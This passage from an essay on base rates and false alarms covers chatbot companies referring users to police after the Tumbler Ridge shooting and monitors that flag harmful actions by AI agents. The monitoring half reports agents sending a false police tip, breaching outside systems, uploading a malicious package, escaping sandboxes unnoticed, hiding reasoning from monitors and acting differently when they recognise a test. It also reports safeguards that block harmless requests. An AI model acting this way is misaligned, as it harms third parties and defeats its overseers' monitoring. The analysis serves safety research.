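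A more accurate classifier would not have changed this decision, because the software had already flagged the account and people had reviewed it. The ban did little good because the shooter used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone can make things worse, because the company can no longer monitor someone it has reason to worry about.

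Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Officers would have visited someone who had written about violence but would not act on it for another eight months. They might have found weapons or put her in touch with help, or they might have talked to her and left.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for the company to consider the danger imminent, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds its software uses.

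The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before late February, so the new criteria may have been in place before the attack. It doesn't mention any check of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. Such a check would have taken little work, because OpenAI could have limited it to cases that reviewers had already considered referring.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune (2026)). Families of victims have sued the company, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

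### Why one missed case lowers the threshold

When a chatbot company flags a user but doesn't call the police, and the user later attacks someone, the warning signs are easy to see in hindsight. Reporters find the flagged account, families sue, and politicians ask why nobody called the police. But they see only the attacker's account. To judge the decision not to call, they would also need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

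False alarms usually stay hidden. Someone the police visited because of a chatbot conversation has good reason not to talk about it, and may not know what prompted the visit. The company may never learn the outcome. When a visit prevents an attack, there is also no evidence that it did. The cases that reach the public are mostly ones where police made an arrest or a reporter obtained a police report.

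A company therefore faces strong pressure to avoid missed cases and very little to avoid false alarms. OpenAI's concerns about false alarms may have seemed sensible before Tumbler Ridge became a scandal, but they were hard to defend in public afterward. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson critically cites the company's statement that too many referrals could distress young people when officers arrived unannounced. The statement is true, even though such distress is minor compared with eight deaths.

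A lower threshold may still be the right choice, but judging that requires counting both missed attackers and needless referrals. Suppose a lower threshold raises a company's police referrals from 200 a quarter to 2,000 and identifies one more person a year who would otherwise kill eight people. If police visits prevent half of such attacks, the change saves four lives a year on average and leads to 7,200 more visits. If those visits caused one death per 1,800, they would cancel the benefit, even before counting arrests, injuries or forced hospital stays. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether a real program is above or below that death rate.

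### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It disclosed the figure on October 30, when it also announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about weapons and past attacks, and a plan to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone fixates on violence (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*).

With a billion weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every five million people. At that rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, far fewer than the 10,000 false referrals a year in the earlier example, so its threshold for calling the police must still be high. If 1,000 users a year committed attacks, 800 referrals couldn't include all of them, even if every referral were correct.

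Readers can learn almost nothing about accuracy from the figure. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many conversations or users the referrals came from, which countries received them, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that OpenAI gave no number for bans, paused accounts or ended chats. Without earlier figures, outsiders can't tell how much the change in criteria raised the number of referrals.

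OpenAI also said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

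The Brazilian referral may have saved a child's life. If the accusation is true, few people would want the company to have stayed silent. But two chosen examples can't show how the other referrals turned out. The lawyer's complaint is also reasonable, because a threat can look different if the chatbot encouraged it or the user was writing a story. Investigators should therefore get both sides of the exchange.

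OpenAI already publishes better statistics about other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. For the second half of 2025, it also reported how many requests led it to disclose data (one of ten emergency requests, for example) and how many accounts were affected. OpenAI could report its own referrals the same way. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but the company hasn't said which figures it will include.

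### Should companies have a duty to warn?

In the 1976 Tarasoff case, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A similar rule for chatbot companies would require them to act on some threats instead of letting them decide whether to act. Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report.

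The best argument for a duty to report threats is that a company's employees may be the only people who have read a user's plan to kill someone, which leaves the intended victim no other way to find out. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, such as avoiding bad publicity and keeping users' trust. A public rule would hold every company to the same standard, and voters could argue about where to set it. Companies already make these reports, so the rule would reduce users' privacy less than it would if nobody were reading their conversations.

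A duty to warn suits chatbot companies less well than therapists. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what they meant and can see them again next week, while a reviewer at a chatbot company has only text from a stranger who may be joking, writing a novel or venting. Therapists also see dozens of patients rather than a billion, so a duty that occasionally leads a therapist to give a mistaken warning could lead a chatbot company to give thousands.

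Liability could make this worse. If courts punish a company for failing to report a user but never for a mistaken report, its safest policy is to report every doubtful case. The police would then have to sort through the false flags with less information than the company had. Some users would stop confiding in chatbots, including people whom a calm answer might have helped. Others would switch to models that run on their own computers, where no company can see the conversation. A company with users worldwide would also have to decide whether to report people to police forces that might mistreat them.

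A narrow duty to report would avoid much of this if it applied only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the user seriously intends to hurt someone soon. A high classifier score alone would never be enough. The law would protect companies that decide in good faith not to report, and penalize both reckless reports and reckless failures to report. The public hasn't seen the Tumbler Ridge messages, so it's unclear whether this rule would have covered that case.

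The case for requiring companies to call the police is much weaker for suicide than for violence. There is no unsuspecting victim to warn, a huge number of people are in distress, and the evidence on forced hospital stays in borderline cases is discouraging. Messaging someone the user has chosen is a better default. The exception is when a user seems about to die and nobody else can reach them.

### What a company would have to publish

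Outsiders could judge a program like OpenAI's if the company published these figures every six months, separately for suicide and violence:

- the number of users monitored, by country
- the number flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and what the reviewers decided
- the number of help messages, notices, ended chats, bans and police referrals
- the time from the message to the flag, the review and the response
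- the result of each police referral, including no action, a hospital stay, an arrest, a charge or an injury
- the number of users later found to have attacked someone or died by suicide, and how far each case had got through the review process
- the share of bans and account pauses reversed on appeal
- the dates of any changes to the criteria

Missed cases are the hardest to count. For violence, police could tell the company when a suspect in a serious attack had an account, and the company could check whether it had flagged that account. For distress, reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged conversations, with names removed. If 0.15% of users show signs of risk and the software catches 90% of them, only about one unflagged user in 6,700 would be a missed case, so the sample should include extra conversations that scored just below the threshold for flagging.

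PPV is also hard to measure for violence, because a police visit may change what happens next. The company could at least ask the police whether they found evidence of a real plan. It could publish these totals without identifying anyone or revealing the phrases its software looks for.

Unlike health systems, chatbot companies also have enough users to test some changes quickly. VHA would need decades to find out whether its calls prevent deaths. OpenAI won't learn about most deaths, but up to 1.5 million of its users a week express a risk of self-harm or suicide. It could randomly vary the wording of its help messages and learn within days which version leads more people to open a helpline's page.

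## Monitors that flag dangerous actions by AI systems

AI companies monitor their own models as well as their users. Many models now work as agents that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. Sometimes they do things that nobody authorized. In July 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while Anthropic was testing it on randomly selected web pages.

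Harmful actions by AI systems are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, as can a program that flags patients at risk of suicide. But engineers can do things with an AI system that nobody can do with a patient, such as rerunning it from the moment before it acted.

### What a monitor reads and what it can trigger

A monitor can read a user's requests, the model's outputs, the actions it takes, and the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor is now often a language model itself, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

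Each kind of evidence leaves something out. A request can show that a user wants help with an attack, but not that an agent is about to cause harm by itself. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or destroying somebody's work. Written reasoning can reveal the agent's purpose, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they read it than when they see only actions. But monitors can't see any reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

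The response to a flagged action can range from saving a record to shutting the agent down. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter monitor that Anthropic built for its own tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

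| Response to a flag | What a false flag costs |
|---|---|
| Save a record for later | Storage, and some privacy |
| Ask a person to review it | A few minutes of staff time |
| Send the request to a weaker model | A worse answer |
| Block one action | A delay, or a task left unfinished |
| Shut the agent down | Lost work, and possibly a system left half changed |

### Two checks on a rare event

Suppose agents take ten million actions, of which 100 (one in 100,000) are harmful. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV) would be about 0.9%.

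Now suppose a second check examines only the flagged actions. It also has 90% sensitivity, but its false-positive rate is 1%. It flags 81 of the 90 harmful actions and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, which raises the PPV to about 45%. But the two checks together catch only 81% of all harmful actions, because both checks have to flag an action.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught (of 100) | False flags | PPV |
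|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both checks must flag, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both must flag, but the second confirms 20% of false flags | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |
| Either check can flag, independent errors | 99 | 110,000 | 0.09% |

A company can pause an agent as soon as the first check flags an action, then shut it down or report an incident only if the second check agrees. The pauses then catch 90% of harmful actions, and nearly half of the shutdowns and reports involve actions that were in fact harmful.

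The base rate in the example is realistic for ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarizes results from Anthropic's automated monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model got around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and transferred data without authorization in fewer than one in 500,000. The true rates could be higher, since these count only what the monitoring caught.

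In some settings the base rate is much higher. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. If a monitor judged whole runs like these with the first check's error rates, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. As with patients leaving a psychiatric ward, moving to a higher-risk group raises PPV more than improving the monitor does. Companies can therefore justify much stronger responses to flags in such tests than to flags raised while a model works on an office worker's spreadsheet.

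Anthropic also used a two-stage search after Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests. As it explained in September 2026, an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken about 370 people a year to do by hand. The search found the four incidents that staff already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is compatible with a sensitivity as low as about 40%.

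### Why two checks make the same mistakes

A harmless action flagged by the first check is usually more likely than other harmless actions to be flagged by the second, but the 45% figure assumes that it isn't. Most harmless actions that trigger a monitor look dangerous, such as an agent deleting a database that it created an hour earlier. If the second check flags 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, the PPV falls to 3.9%.

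Overlapping misses matter most when either check alone can raise a flag. If each check misses ten harmful actions in 100 and their errors are independent, the two together would miss only one. If both miss the same actions, together they still miss ten, and the second check adds only false flags.

Anthropic found a blind spot when it tested its monitors on three of the four incidents. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three. The classifiers in auto mode, which check an agent's actions in products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitors treated the harm as simulated.

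A second monitor reading the same reasoning would probably have failed the same way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of its hacking exercise, found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It found similar results in models from other companies, so using a different company's model as the monitor may not solve the problem. It makes more sense to have one check read the reasoning and another see only the actions.

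Human reviewers miss different things than automated monitors do, but they get tired. In the example, 111 of every 112 flags from the first check are false, and reading all the flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. Clinicians who received more reminders accepted fewer of them, and people reviewing AI agents will probably also start clicking past flags without reading them carefully. If hurried reviewers recognized only 60% of the harmful actions they saw, the two checks together would catch 54 of the 100 harmful actions in the example instead of 81.

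### Actions that nobody catches in time

A monitor can't flag actions in a system where it isn't running, just as REACH VET can't flag veterans who never visit VHA. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts in which models also had access, and the fourth incident was in that set. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap. The filters' sensitivity for those chats was zero, regardless of how well they had performed in testing.

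Learning of a dangerous action late can be as bad as a gap in monitoring. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false tip on July 18, but Philadelphia police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, almost 12 weeks later. The harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

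Anthropic disclosed the tip in an October 9 report, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. It said most were cases of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The instructions in the Philadelphia case were also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that they forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

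A monitor's sensitivity therefore has to be measured by a deadline, just as PPV has to be measured over a follow-up period. A search that finds every harmful action after three months has a sensitivity of 100% if the purpose is to compile an annual report, but 0% if the purpose is to prevent harm. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This prevents a repeat, but it also makes the tests less like how customers use the models.

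### Who gets blocked by mistake

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If misuse is rare, this trigger rate is almost equal to the false-positive rate. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves misuse, and the safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions. Even if they caught every case of misuse, only one trigger in 500 would be correct.

Many of these false flags are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocking harmless requests is easier to defend when the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of nothing.

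But an average over all sessions doesn't show which users are most affected by false alarms. In June 2026, a tester called seconds0 gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
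| High school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | None |

The 36% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because it depends on how many biology questions the tester included. Anthropic had said it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being, so the classifier was largely doing what the company intended, even when it redirected a biology teacher's questions. In August the company narrowed the safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its testing.

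Security researchers have a similar problem, because they look for the same software flaws as attackers, but to fix them. Suppose 1% of sessions involve security work, and the safeguards interrupt 80% of those and 1% of the rest. The safeguards would then interrupt only about 1.8% of all sessions, but security researchers could hardly use the model.

Anthropic now lets some of these users apply for looser safeguards, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions verification programs for security and life sciences teams. Checking who is asking gives the company information that the request doesn't contain, so it can reduce false flags without missing more attackers. Verification probably works better for a hospital or a large security firm than for a student working alone.

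False blocks also hinder outside scrutiny. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Users could see those blocks, but according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's use for AI research, a policy it reversed after a backlash. Users who don't know about a restriction can't appeal it and will blame the model for a poor answer.

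The pressure that followed Tumbler Ridge also affects these monitors. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says several weaker models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the new classifier interrupts programmers more often while adding very little safety.

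### What a block does to the evidence

A block that always works is the extreme case of label contamination because it prevents every event. If a monitor stops an agent from deleting a folder, the records won't show whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of a customer's data. Staff have to judge what would have happened, and they may be too ready to agree with the monitor if they know it flagged the action.

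Training a model on what its monitor catches causes a different problem, because a drop in flags could mean either that the model takes fewer harmful actions or that the monitor misses more of them. Suppose the monitor in the example flags 90 of 100 harmful actions, and developers train the model to avoid whatever got flagged. Afterward, the monitor flags only nine. The training may have worked, leaving ten harmful actions, of which the monitor misses one, so its sensitivity is still 90%. Or the model may still take 100 harmful actions, 91 of them in forms the monitor doesn't detect, so its sensitivity has fallen to 9%.

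Developers may weaken a monitor without intending to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a model can gain control over what it writes in its reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text that other models wrote. This doesn't show that models are hiding anything, but it makes a monitor that relies on candid reasoning less dependable. According to a section heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

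The best protection is to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement. If the training monitor's flags fall by 90% while the separate monitor's hardly fall, the model has probably learned to evade the training monitor rather than stop the behavior.

### Replays and planted cases

Engineers can restore a transcript up to a chosen point and rerun the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) to see what it would do if no one responded to the flag. They can also let a blocked action run on a copy of the system it targeted to see what it would have destroyed. These tests provide much of the information a holdout group would, without leaving anyone in danger.

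Replays can also show how much an outcome depended on luck. In one incident that Anthropic studied, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The researchers also varied the evidence available to the models. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when they added signs that the attack was unauthorized. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5 until that evidence was unambiguous.

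Companies can also plant known harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches, rather than wait for harmful actions to happen. With 500 planted cases and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. At a base rate of one in 100,000, agents would have to take about 50 million actions before 500 harmful ones occurred naturally, and someone would still have to find the ones the monitor missed.

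*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic. The test gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%. Anthropic also used the test to tune auto mode. VHA has no comparable way to try out a new response in a few days.

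As in case-control studies, planted cases may be easier to recognize than real ones, and the share that turn out badly is not a base rate. Planted cases also cover only situations that somebody has thought of. For example, before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both had no solution within its scope and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

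The response is usually milder, too. At a PPV of 0.9%, the first check in the example pauses an agent about 112 times for each harmful action it stops. If each pause costs $5 in lost time, pausing is worthwhile when the average harmful action would do more than about $560 of damage. If each response instead cost $20,000, as assumed earlier for a stay in a locked ward, the damage would have to exceed $2.2 million. Some pauses cost far more than $5, such as one that interrupts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records. But patients held by mistake can also lose their jobs or their trust in doctors, and pausing an agent by mistake doesn't cause those harms.

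### Models that recognize a test

Replays and planted cases are useful only if a model behaves in them as it does in real use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how treating the situation as a test changed the model's behavior. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

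A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of a problem anyway. They have good reason to, because Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

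*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes how AI systems might become harder to monitor. AISI's December report found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning cannot check thinking that a model does not write down. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

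AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version of Mythos tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor's sensitivity can't be calculated from these figures because the other 55% of attempts include some that failed. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

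People also change their behavior when they know someone is watching, as soldiers did when their health forms carried their names. But suicidal patients as a group don't get much better at concealment from one year to the next, while AI models can. A company may also run millions of copies of the same model, so a monitor's blind spot for one copy applies to all of them. Sensitivity measured on last year's models may greatly overstate a monitor's sensitivity to this year's, so companies need to measure it again before each release.
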